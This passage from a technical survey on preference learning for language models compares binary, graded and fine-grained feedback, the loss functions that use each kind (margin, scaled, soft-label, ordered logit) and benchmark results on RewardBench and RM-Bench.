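| True gap $d$ | Chance that the better answer wins | Share of the information in $z$ that the choice preserves | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 16 |
| 3 | 95% | 14% | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2% | 602 |

If the rater could report $z$, 12 observations would be enough in every row. A binary choice is therefore very efficient when two answers are nearly equal in quality, but inefficient when the gap is large, because the better answer nearly always wins and the result adds little information. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) makes the same observation about such pairs.

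A developer who only wants to rank two answers doesn't need to know whether their rewards differ by 3 or 5. But the size of the gap changes the policy that results from training with a KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the better answer rather than the worse one by $e^3 \approx 20$ if the gap is 3, and by $e^5 \approx 148$ if it is 5.

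The calculation is biased toward real-valued feedback because it assumes that raters can report $z$ without adding further error. People will probably add some when they turn an impression into a number.

### Recovering the gap from noisy choices

Defenders of binary labels have a good reply, which is that nobody has to rely on one comparison. Under Bradley-Terry, an answer that wins a share $p$ of many comparisons is ahead by

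$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is possible because the raters make mistakes. A rater who never made mistakes would choose A over both C and D every time, and the developer would learn only that A is best.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study a rater who compares sequences of actions by their total reward. They prove that if the rater's errors follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the data are unlimited, comparisons of sequences of every length determine the reward of every step that can occur. They also prove that if the rater makes no errors, in some tasks the comparisons determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero.

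Liu and colleagues reach a related result for labels with any number of levels. They code a label as a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for "the first answer is better" and 0.5 for a tie. They assume that the label's mean equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. The usual loss is linear in the label, so the expected loss depends only on that mean. Binary and finer labels therefore lead to the same reward model with unlimited data.

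With limited data, finer labels are better because they vary less. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 0.16. A three-level label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 has the same mean but a variance of 0.06. It therefore takes about 2.7 times as many binary labels to estimate the mean equally well. On this account, coarse labels require more data but don't bias the reward model.

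A reward model can learn about the size of reward gaps even without repeated comparisons. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ResponseRank* with simulated items that had 20 random attributes each and true rewards assigned by a random neural network. They trained a small Bradley-Terry reward model on 50 comparisons. Over 100 runs, the sizes of its predicted gaps had an average correlation of 0.53 with the true sizes. Their own method, which also used simulated response times, reached 0.68.

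The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.53 again when the simulated raters always chose the better item. With no rater errors to learn from, it must have learned the gaps by generalising from one pair to another. Suppose the reward depends on accuracy and brevity. Choices between long accurate answers and short vague ones show how much brevity makes up for a loss of accuracy, and the same trade-off applies to pairs that nobody has compared.

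### Where the recovery breaks down

Skalse and colleagues' theorem assumes that raters compare each pair many times. With the usual single comparison per pair, the reward model depends entirely on generalisation, which works well only between similar items. Kaufmann and colleagues drew all their items from one pool. They point out that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

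Real reward models also do poorly on questions of taste. *Beyond the Binary* found that scores from reward models trained on binary choices correlated only weakly with the preferences of users as a whole when a prompt had several correct answers or when the two answers being compared paraphrased each other. One rater's choice cannot show whether users are split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

*GOPO* (2026) trains the policy on the ranks of the rewards and ignores their sizes. This protects the policy from gaps between rewards that don't reflect real differences in quality, but it also discards the partly correct gaps that Kaufmann and colleagues found.

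Repeating the comparison helps less when raters are nearly unanimous. If all 100 raters choose the same answer, the data are compatible with any gap above about 3.5, and the formula for $d$ gives infinity. Extra raters would help even less in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice, because they would only confirm that people notice both faults about equally often.

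The recovery also depends on knowing how raters make mistakes. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) stresses that nothing can be learned about preferences from choice frequencies without an assumption about the noise. Suppose a rater judges answer $x$ better by 1 on 70% of occasions and answer $y$ better by 4 on the other 30%. On average $y$ is better by 0.5, yet $x$ wins 70% of the comparisons, and Bradley-Terry puts $x$ ahead by 0.85. The paper's remedy is to record how long each choice takes. People generally decide faster when the gap is larger, so unusually quick choices of $y$ would be a sign that the majority may be misleading.

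Estimates of reward gaps can be wrong if raters choose by a slightly different formula from the one the developer assumes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* considers raters who choose the first answer with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two rewards. Such raters prefer a reward of 0.9 to one of 0.3 in 75% of cases, and they prefer 0.09 to 0.03 equally often. The gap is ten times larger in the first pair, but the standard Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimated gap of 1.1 for both. A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell which formula is right, because the rewards are hidden.

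### Why choices on separate prompts cannot identify the best model

Training has to weigh the gaps in quality between answers on many prompts against one another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the model the developer would like best if it sees only which of two answers is better on each prompt, however many such labels it has.

For the proof, suppose training can produce only two models, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, which differ only in how they answer two prompts, a question about boiling eggs and a question about a tax deadline. $\pi_1$ gives the ideal egg answer but an outdated deadline. $\pi_2$ adds some padding to the egg answer but gives the right deadline. The developer could be a recipe site or a tax adviser. Both rank all answers to each prompt in the same order, but they care about the prompts to different degrees.

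| Developer | Gain from the better egg answer | Gain from the better tax answer | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | 3 | 1 | $\pi_1$ |
| Tax adviser | 1 | 3 | $\pi_2$ |

1. Suppose that some algorithm $f$ always returns the developer's preferred model, given the dataset $D$ of binary labels.
2. The two developers agree on every comparison within a prompt, so they produce the same dataset: $D_{\text{recipe}} = D_{\text{tax}}$.
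3. An algorithm returns the same output for the same input, so $f(D_{\text{recipe}}) = f(D_{\text{tax}})$.
4. If that output is $\pi_1$, it is wrong for the tax adviser. If it is $\pi_2$, it is wrong for the recipe site. Either way, $f$ doesn't always return the preferred model, which contradicts step 1.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the two datasets stay identical at any size. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the algorithm would be wrong at least half the time for one of the developers.

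The proof assumes that training cannot produce a third model with both the ideal egg answer and the right deadline. If it could, the binary labels would identify that model as the best. In practice, the KL penalty and the network's limited size rule out many such models. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the examples the loss ended higher than it began. This is consistent with trade-offs between prompts, though overfitting could produce the same pattern.

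Trade-offs also arise within a single prompt, because a language model samples its answers. Suppose one policy writes egg answer A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time, while another always writes B. If the rewards are 0.92 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.10 for D, the first policy is better, with an average of 0.84. If B's reward were 0.90, the second policy would be better, even though the order of the three answers would be the same.

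Whitfill and Slocum also work out what information would be enough. If the developer's preferences between models obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory, they are equivalent to ranking models by

$$U(\pi)=\sum_{x}\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

and another reward function $r'$ gives the same ranking of models exactly when

$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts without any effect, since every model has to answer every prompt. Comparisons therefore don't need to establish whether the best answer about eggs deserves a higher score than the best answer about tax. The scale $a$, however, has to be the same for all prompts, and binary labels let it vary. Real-valued gaps on a common scale would prevent this, and the researchers propose to collect them by asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer.

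The theorem treats each label as a fact about which answer is better, so it doesn't directly cover how often raters prefer one answer to another. Bradley-Terry models those frequencies by expressing every gap in units of rater noise, which gives a common scale only if raters are equally noisy on every prompt. If they are three times as noisy on prompts about tax as on prompts about eggs, a gap of 3 on tax produces the same 73% win rate as a gap of 1 on eggs.

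Counting wins ignores how large each win is. How much this matters in practice depends on whether one model tends to win by more than the other. Suppose model A is better on 600 prompts and model B on 400. If both win by 1 point on average, counting wins picks the right model. If A wins by 1 point on average and B by 2, B's total margin is 800 points to A's 600, and counting wins picks the wrong model. The danger is greatest when one model has better style and the other makes fewer serious errors.

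### How far from the best model training can end up

The theorem shows that an algorithm can choose wrongly, but not how bad the mistake can be. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* gives a lower bound on how bad it is in the worst case. The paper treats a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering. It assumes that further training only changes which strategy the model uses for which prompts, and that the model cannot tell all prompts apart.

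Suppose the model cannot distinguish three prompts and has to use one strategy for all of them. The rewards below follow the pattern of an example in the paper, with numbers filled in.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total reward | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The rank points come from the Borda count, a voting rule that gives 2 points for first place on a prompt, 1 for second and 0 for last. Earlier research showed that standard RLHF makes the same choices as this rule, so it picks the direct strategy, although the careful one earns the most reward. The careful strategy never comes first, and the rankings don't record that it loses narrowly on two prompts and avoids a failure on the third.

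The general result is a lower bound on distortion, which is the best average reward training could have achieved divided by the average reward it did achieve. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any algorithm that learns from error-free comparisons, there is some goal for which the distortion grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. With the noisy raters described above, who choose in proportion to the rewards, the bound grows in proportion to $m$. Both bounds are for the least favourable goal, so they don't show that ordinary preference training loses anything like that much.

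The paper argues that reasoning is a realistic case. A model that backtracks, stopping to check and revise its work, resembles the careful strategy because it wastes time on easy problems but avoids some failures on hard ones. For each of 50 questions, the researchers took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as a human annotator would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The judge was a language model, and the researchers did not train a policy on its choices, so the test supports only the claim that comparisons can penalise backtracking.

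In the three-prompt example, binary labels can pick the right strategy even though a full, error-free ranking picks the wrong one. If raters gave a thumbs up to every answer worth more than 0.5, the careful strategy would get three thumbs up, the direct strategy two and the specialised strategy one. The paper therefore suggests telling raters to call a tie unless one answer is significantly better, but says this works only for problems where a coarse idea of success is enough.

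### Which other labels share the problem

Graded preference labels avoid the theorem's conclusion only if each grade means the same thing on every prompt. If raters use "much better" for a difference that is large for the question at hand, the recipe site and the tax adviser could both give that label to the ideal egg answer and the right deadline. Their datasets would again be identical, and the same proof would apply. Whitfill and Slocum make a similar objection to rating scales, since an answer scored 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one scored 1 out of 5.

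If both developers instead reserved "much better" for gaps above 2, the recipe site would use it only for eggs and the tax adviser only for tax. An algorithm could then tell the two developers apart, but it still couldn't separate gaps of 3 and 4, which fall in the same grade. A developer therefore has to know what the grades mean, but Afsharrad and colleagues note that common training methods attach a margin or a weight to each grade by intuition, without a model of how people assign the grades.

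A binary label can avoid the theorem's limit if it compares whole models. Asking the developer to choose between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ is enough to distinguish the recipe site from the tax adviser. But Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to choose between two commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, and the choice would still provide only one bit of information about thousands of prompts.

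Gambles let raters compare prompts with less effort. A rater could choose between fixing the egg answer for certain and fixing the tax answer with probability $p$. The tax adviser values the fixes at 1 and 3, so the adviser switches from the certain fix to the gamble when $p$ rises above $1/3$. This switching point is the ratio of the two gains, and seven binary choices, each halving the remaining range, locate it to within one percentage point.

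Skalse and colleagues prove the general version for sequences of actions. Choices between gambles determine the total reward of each sequence up to a common shift and a positive scale. This result assumes that raters consistently choose by expected reward, which real people may not do. Whitfill and Slocum mention gambles as a direction for future work.

A developer could also keep the comparisons and add a few real-valued judgements. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* cites a result from voting theory that a number of such judgements growing only with the square of $\log m$ is enough to keep the distortion below a fixed bound, however many strategies there are. The extra judgements could flag especially poor answers or record the size of a particular preference. The bound holds only if these judgements reflect the true reward, and the paper does not settle how to design and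 calibrate them.

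## Graded preference labels and how models learn from them

Graded preference labels show which of two responses a rater prefers and by how much. For example, a rater might label response A "much better" than D but only "slightly better" than C. How much a reward model learns from these grades depends on how raters apply them and on how the loss function uses them in training.

### Collecting grades

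*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open language models, describes a dataset of more than 1.4 million comparisons. Raters chose the better of two answers and then graded it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, an option that also covered "unsure". The share of comparisons given the lowest grade rose sharply over 14 weekly batches because the models had improved and raters found it harder to tell two good answers apart.

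Meta did not publish those labels, so most of the experiments below use Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", plus one for pairs in which neither response was valid. They left out a tie option so that raters would look closely at small differences. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result to a whole number from −3 to 3. A 0 therefore means that raters disagreed about which response was better. The researchers dropped these pairs, which were 22% of the total, and any pairs whose three closest labels were more than two apart. That left 7,118 pairs.

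Agreement on the raw labels was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). It rose to 0.878 after cleaning, which kept the closest labels and dropped the contested pairs. Much of that rise comes from the selection itself, which would increase agreement even among careless raters, so the raw figure is a better measure of how consistently people grade.

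The same raters had also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-level scale. The preference grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between those ratings. But when two answers had the same rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a comparison can pick up differences too small to change a five-level rating.

### Four ways to train on a grade

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A 2 points above both C and D. This gap, $s$, is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(s)$, is 0.13 for both pairs, and training widens both gaps equally. Four other losses use the grade $k$ to treat the pairs differently.

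**Margin loss.** *Llama 2* subtracts a margin from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s-m(k)\big)$$

In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. The loss on A and D becomes $-\log\sigma(2-3)=1.31$, which is high because the lead of 2 points is smaller than the margin of 3.

**Scaled loss.** Wang and colleagues multiply the loss instead:

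$$\mathcal{L}=-m(k)\,\log\sigma(s)$$

With a weight of 3, the loss on A and D is 0.38. This has the same effect as including the pair three times in the training data.

**Soft labels.** A third method converts the grade into a probability $p(k)$ that the winner really is better:

$$\mathcal{L}=-p(k)\log\sigma(s)-\big(1-p(k)\big)\log\sigma(-s)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues trace the method to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. As an example, they give a probability of 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.75 for "slightly better". The loss on A and D is then 0.23. The loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.9 for a probability of 0.95 and 1.1 for 0.75.

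**Ordered logit.** The first three losses need numbers that the developer has to choose. Afsharrad and colleagues learn them from the data, with a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It assumes that the rater perceives the true gap plus a random logistic error, as in Bradley-Terry, and then reports the interval into which the perceived gap falls. Thresholds $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ separate the grades, so that

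$$P(k\mid s)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s)$$

for the winner's three grades, with $\zeta_4=\infty$. Perceived gaps between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$ count as ties, and negative thresholds separate the grades in favour of the other answer. The loss is $-\log P(k\mid s)$. If the learned thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a gap of 2 gives "much better" a probability of 0.27, and the loss on A and D is 1.31. That equals the margin loss, and for the top grade the two formulas are in fact identical, with $\zeta_3$ as the margin.

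They differ for the lower grades. The table shows how strongly each loss changes the gap when the gap is 2. Training widens the gap if the number is positive and narrows it if the number is negative.

| Loss | A over D, "much better" | A over C, "slightly better" | Gap at which A over C settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | +0.12 | +0.12 | none |
| Margin | +0.73 | +0.27 | none |
| Scaled | +0.36 | +0.12 | none |
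| Soft label | +0.07 | −0.13 | 1.1 |
| Ordered logit | +0.73 | −0.44 | 1.0 |

Under the margin and scaled losses, a "slightly better" label only weakens the push to widen the gap between the two scores, so neither loss can correct a reward model that scores A too far above C. Soft labels and the ordered logit can, because they treat the label as evidence that the gap is small.

If these thresholds are right, a grade preserves 84% of the Fisher information in the rater's perceived gap when the true gap is 3, while a binary choice preserves 14%. The calculation assumes that every rater uses the same thresholds on every prompt. Graded labels must meet this same condition to fall outside Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

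When the thresholds are learned and every training pair already falls in the right interval, each doubling of all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite solution is best in this case, and they add a penalty on the squared thresholds to stop the growth. They also prove that the thresholds must be symmetric, with $\zeta_{-k}=-\zeta_k$, if raters grade a gap the same way whichever answer is ahead. They tested a symmetric version and one that learns all six thresholds separately.

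### RewardBench and RM-Bench

Researchers usually test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers and counting how often the better one gets the higher score. RewardBench, the most common benchmark in this literature, has 2,985 such pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A model's score is its average accuracy over the four.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that such benchmarks often pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In their benchmark, GPT-4o writes both answers to most prompts, and the worse one contains a subtle error. In one wrong answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66. RM-Bench includes short,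 detailed and formatted versions of every answer, and its "hard" comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. On these, a leading reward model of 2024 was right 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Both benchmarks check only which of two answers gets the higher reward. A reward model that put A equally far ahead of C and D would be scored correct on both pairs. The benchmarks can therefore show whether grades help a reward model pick the better answer, but not whether it has learned how much better that answer is.

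By this measure, the first two losses helped only a little. The margin raised the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model on its own test pairs from 62.5% to 63.0%. The gain was largest on pairs that raters had graded "significantly better", where the larger margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%, but they slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. The margins also pushed the rewards towards two clusters, one high and one low, so the finer labels made the rewards more binary. This fits the table above, in which the margin loss only widens gaps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew.

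Wang and colleagues compared the losses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, plain Bradley-Terry and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. A model trained by regression to predict the five-level helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The researchers conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Ratings and graded preferences did complement each other, since a model trained first on the ratings and then on the graded preferences with the scaled loss scored 93.7.

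### The wisdom of the crowd

Anyone who uses soft labels needs a reason why "slightly better" should mean 0.75 and not 0.65. In their study of ordinal feedback, Liu and colleagues justify the number by assuming that a label's average equals the share of people who prefer the answer. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd. The name refers to a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Many were far off, but their average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

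In this view, a grade behaves like an average of binary votes, so a label of 0.75 is equivalent to three of four voters choosing A. A developer could turn it back into a binary label by drawing "A" with a probability of 0.75 and "C" otherwise. The random draw adds noise, so the binary label cannot be more informative than the graded one.

Liu and colleagues' formal result concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise in a dataset of a given size. The lower it is, the stronger the guarantee that a low training loss carries over to new data. They prove that, for both reward models and DPO, this complexity is never higher with graded labels that satisfy their assumption than with binary ones. The theorem compares guarantees, so it does not establish how much accuracy a developer will gain. Since binary and graded labels lead to the same reward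 model with unlimited data, the advantage of graded labels should shrink as the dataset grows, which fits Meta's experience with the margin.

To test the theory, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to label 80,000 pairs in four ways and trained two small models on the labeled pairs. The table gives the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Label | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
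|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle level produced about two-thirds of the possible improvement in one model and three-quarters in the other. The four kinds of label did almost equally well on new pairs from the same source as the training data. The gap between the best and worst was about 0.5 percentage points for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma.

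The researchers generated all of these labels from the large model's probabilities, in a way that satisfies their assumption, rather than collecting them from people. The experiment therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether human grades behave the same way. The large model also led the RewardBench ranking at the time. Because finer labels pass on more of its judgement, part of the gain on that benchmark may come from copying a strong model.

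Human raters may well grade the size of the difference between two texts, whereas the theory requires them to report how widely other people would share their preference. Most would call a text "slightly better" than the same text with a spelling mistake, which gives a label of 0.75, although nearly everyone would prefer the correct version. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. That would make the labels fit the theory, if raters can estimate such shares. It would also remove the information that Whitfill and Slocum want, because the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice would get the same grade again.

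### What ties contribute

In theory, reward models can also learn from ties, which are labelled 0.5 and have the lowest loss when the two rewards are equal. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on new pairs from the same source rose by roughly half a point to two points. There was no consistent gain on RewardBench, where both models did slightly worse with half the pairs tied than with none. Training on ties alone failed, since a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same reward.

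Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the gaps. The researchers measured how well each reward model's predicted probabilities matched those of the large model, using a loss that rises steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. Without ties, the loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. With a quarter of the pairs tied, it fell to 0.33 and 0.60. A binary label can only widen the gap between the two rewards in its pair, and ties seem to counteract this. Wang and colleagues dropped their zeros as probable noise, and Meta filtered out pairs of similar answers when it trained Llama 3. If the simulated result holds for human labels, both discarded data that could have kept the gaps from growing too large.

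### The 2026 comparison

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these losses. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and its 2025 successor HelpSteer3, which both use seven levels from −3 to 3, and tested them on both benchmarks, for a total of twelve settings. The figures below are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset. The "all-threshold" loss is related to the ordered logit and adds up a penalty for every threshold that the gap falls on the wrong side of.

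| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit performs best on average, but other methods beat it in five of the twelve settings. For Zephyr trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 76.8 on RewardBench, against 80.7 for soft labels. Each figure comes from a single training run. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately moved some training labels up or down by one level. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with three-quarters of the labels moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. Moving more labels can hardly have improved the model, so differences of three or four points may be chance. The ordered logit's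 lead over the next-best method is rarely that large.

The researchers present the same experiment as evidence that their method tolerates miscalibrated raters. It also suggests that the exact grade contributes little to accuracy on these benchmarks. Moving a label by one level turns "slightly better" into "better" or a tie but almost never reverses the preference, and random shifts partly cancel out over thousands of pairs. When the researchers replaced half the labels with arbitrary ones, which often did reverse the preference, accuracy fell to 75.7.

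All three older methods in the table also use the grades, so the comparison shows which loss uses grades best but gives little evidence about whether grades are worth collecting. The important baseline for that question is plain Bradley-Terry, which appears in only one test, with Llama trained on HelpSteer2. There, the symmetric ordered logit put 282 RewardBench pairs in the wrong order, compared with 433 for Bradley-Terry, a reduction of 35%. This is the strongest result for graded labels in these experiments, though it again comes from one run per method. Part of it may come from extra data, because the ordered logit can learn from pairs at level 0, which a binary loss cannot use. The training set had 8,677 pairs, about the size of HelpSteer2 with those pairs included, whereas Wang and colleagues had 6,766 after removing them.

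Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordered logit made much smaller mistakes than Bradley-Terry. When Bradley-Terry scored the wrong answer higher, the gap averaged 3.83 points and reached 20. The ordered logit's mistakes averaged 0.50 points, 87% less, and none exceeded 2.5. However, the two models may not use the same scale. Dividing every reward by five would shrink all of Bradley-Terry's mistakes by 80% without correcting any of them. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's rewards small, within a few points of zero in the runs that the researchers plotted, while nothing comparable limits Bradley-Terry's. One of Wang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. A fair comparison would divide each mistake by the typical gap between answers under the same model. The scale also matters less in training than it seems, since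 a developer can offset it with the weight of the KL penalty, and GRPO removes it by dividing by the standard deviation.

The most direct way to test whether a reward model has learned the strength of preferences is to have it predict the grade. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric ordered logit predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. In HelpSteer2 as a whole, 22% of pairs are at level 0 (a tie) and 33% are one level away from it. If the test pairs have the same mix, always answering "tie" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The reward model has learned something about strength, but less than it appears to from the raw percentages. Noise in the grades also limits how accurate any model could be.

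The researchers fitted thresholds to the three older kinds of reward model after training. The best of these models came within one level of the correct label only 48.7% of the time, which is worse than always answering "tie". The same model had reached 77.8% on the training pairs, so the thresholds probably suited score gaps that training had inflated. On HelpSteer3, the ordered logit did much better, predicting the exact level about 55% of the time and coming within one level about 85% of the time.

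### Taking the gap from a reward model

A developer who has only binary preference labels can still train the policy on real-valued reward gaps from a reward model. Two methods from 2024 do this within DPO. Let $h$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. It equals $\beta$ times the change from the reference model in the log odds of writing the winner instead of the loser.

DPO with an offset replaces the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(h)$, with $-\log\sigma(h-\Delta)$, where the offset $\Delta$ grows with the difference between the two answers' scores. This is the margin loss applied to the policy. Liu and colleagues note in their study of ordinal feedback that the developer has to tune the offset.

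REBEL replaces the logistic loss with least squares and minimises

$$\Big(h-\big[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big]\Big)^2$$

with the policy from the previous round of training as the reference. The formula follows from the DPO derivation, in which $h$ equals the reward gap exactly when the policy is optimal. If the reward model puts A 3 points ahead of D and $\beta$ is 1, the loss reaches zero when the odds of writing A instead of D are $e^3\approx 20$ times what they were. DPO with an offset has no such stopping point, because its loss keeps falling as the odds rise.

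Both methods train the policy on the full score rather than on a win or a loss, so they do not discretise the score when they use it. However, they add no human judgement. If a reward model trained on binary choices also wrongly scores A 3 points above C, REBEL will train the policy towards the same twentyfold preference for A. A reward model trained on grades might estimate these gaps more accurately.

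A policy can also learn from grades directly. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the HelpSteer2 grades with plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO. Before this training, the model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts for which a language model judges the responses. After it, the three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

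## Separate scores for passages and qualities

Graded labels and real-valued scores still give a whole output a single rating. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu et al., 2023) argues that such a rating carries little information about a long text, because it doesn't show which parts have which faults. On this view, developers gain more from rating passages and qualities separately than from adding levels to a single rating.

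Take two longer answers to the question about a runny yolk:

- E: "Bring a pan of water to the boil. Cook the egg for ten minutes. Then put it in cold water."
- F: "Bring a pan of water to the boil. Cook the egg for six minutes. Then put it in cold water, since cold water is cold."

E gives the wrong time and F ends with a pointless clause. A rater who starts from 1 and takes off 0.3 for any fault gives both answers 0.7, and extra decimal places wouldn't separate them. Plain ticks and crosses for each sentence would:

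| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, accuracy | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| E, style | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| F, accuracy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| F, style | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward in standard practice covers the entire response, and the simplest implementation gives every token the same advantage. If 0.7 is below average, training makes all three sentences of E less likely, including the two good ones. The good sentences also turn up in better answers, so the mistakes average out over many samples, but learning is slower. A single score also fixes how much accuracy counts relative to style. A developer who later decides that accuracy matters more cannot tell from two scores of 0.7 which answer to mark down.

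### Levels, qualities and location

Feedback can be made finer in three independent ways. With more levels, E's score would be 0.72 instead of 0.7. With separate scores for each quality, E would score low for accuracy and high for style. With scores for each passage, the low score would be attached to E's second sentence. The token-level rewards that Li, Wei and colleagues quantised and added noise to are an extreme case of scoring by passage.

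Each mark in the table above has only two levels, but the six marks per answer can together carry up to 6 bits, more than twice the limit for a single five-level score. Researchers often call all three kinds of feedback "fine-grained", and an experiment that changes two of them at once cannot show which one helped.

### A reward at the end of each sentence

Wu and colleagues' method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each category of error and pays out rewards within the text instead of only at its end. The reward for the token $a_t$ at position $t$ is

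$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward model for category $k$, $w_k$ is its weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The final term is the KL penalty, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. Most tokens therefore receive only the penalty, while a token that ends a sentence also receives that sentence's rewards. PPO credits each reward to the tokens before it, most strongly to the nearest ones, and never to later tokens, so a low reward after E's second sentence does not penalize the third.

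Wu and colleagues' detoxification experiment isolates the effect of reward location. As in the Quark experiments, they trained GPT-2 large with toxicity scores from the Perspective API. In one version, the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. In the other, it received a reward for each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. For example, if an empty text scores 0 and the score is 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.7 after the second and third, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0. Their sum, −0.7, is 1 less than the single reward, 0.3. This gap is the same for every text, so the two versions differ only in where the reward falls.

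| Training | Toxicity, worst of four samples | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards. But Wu and colleagues tuned each version separately and chose a KL weight of 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the single reward. A weaker penalty generally lowers toxicity at the expense of fluency, so it may account for some of the difference in toxicity, but it doesn't explain why the text was also more fluent.

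### Finding the location without asking anyone

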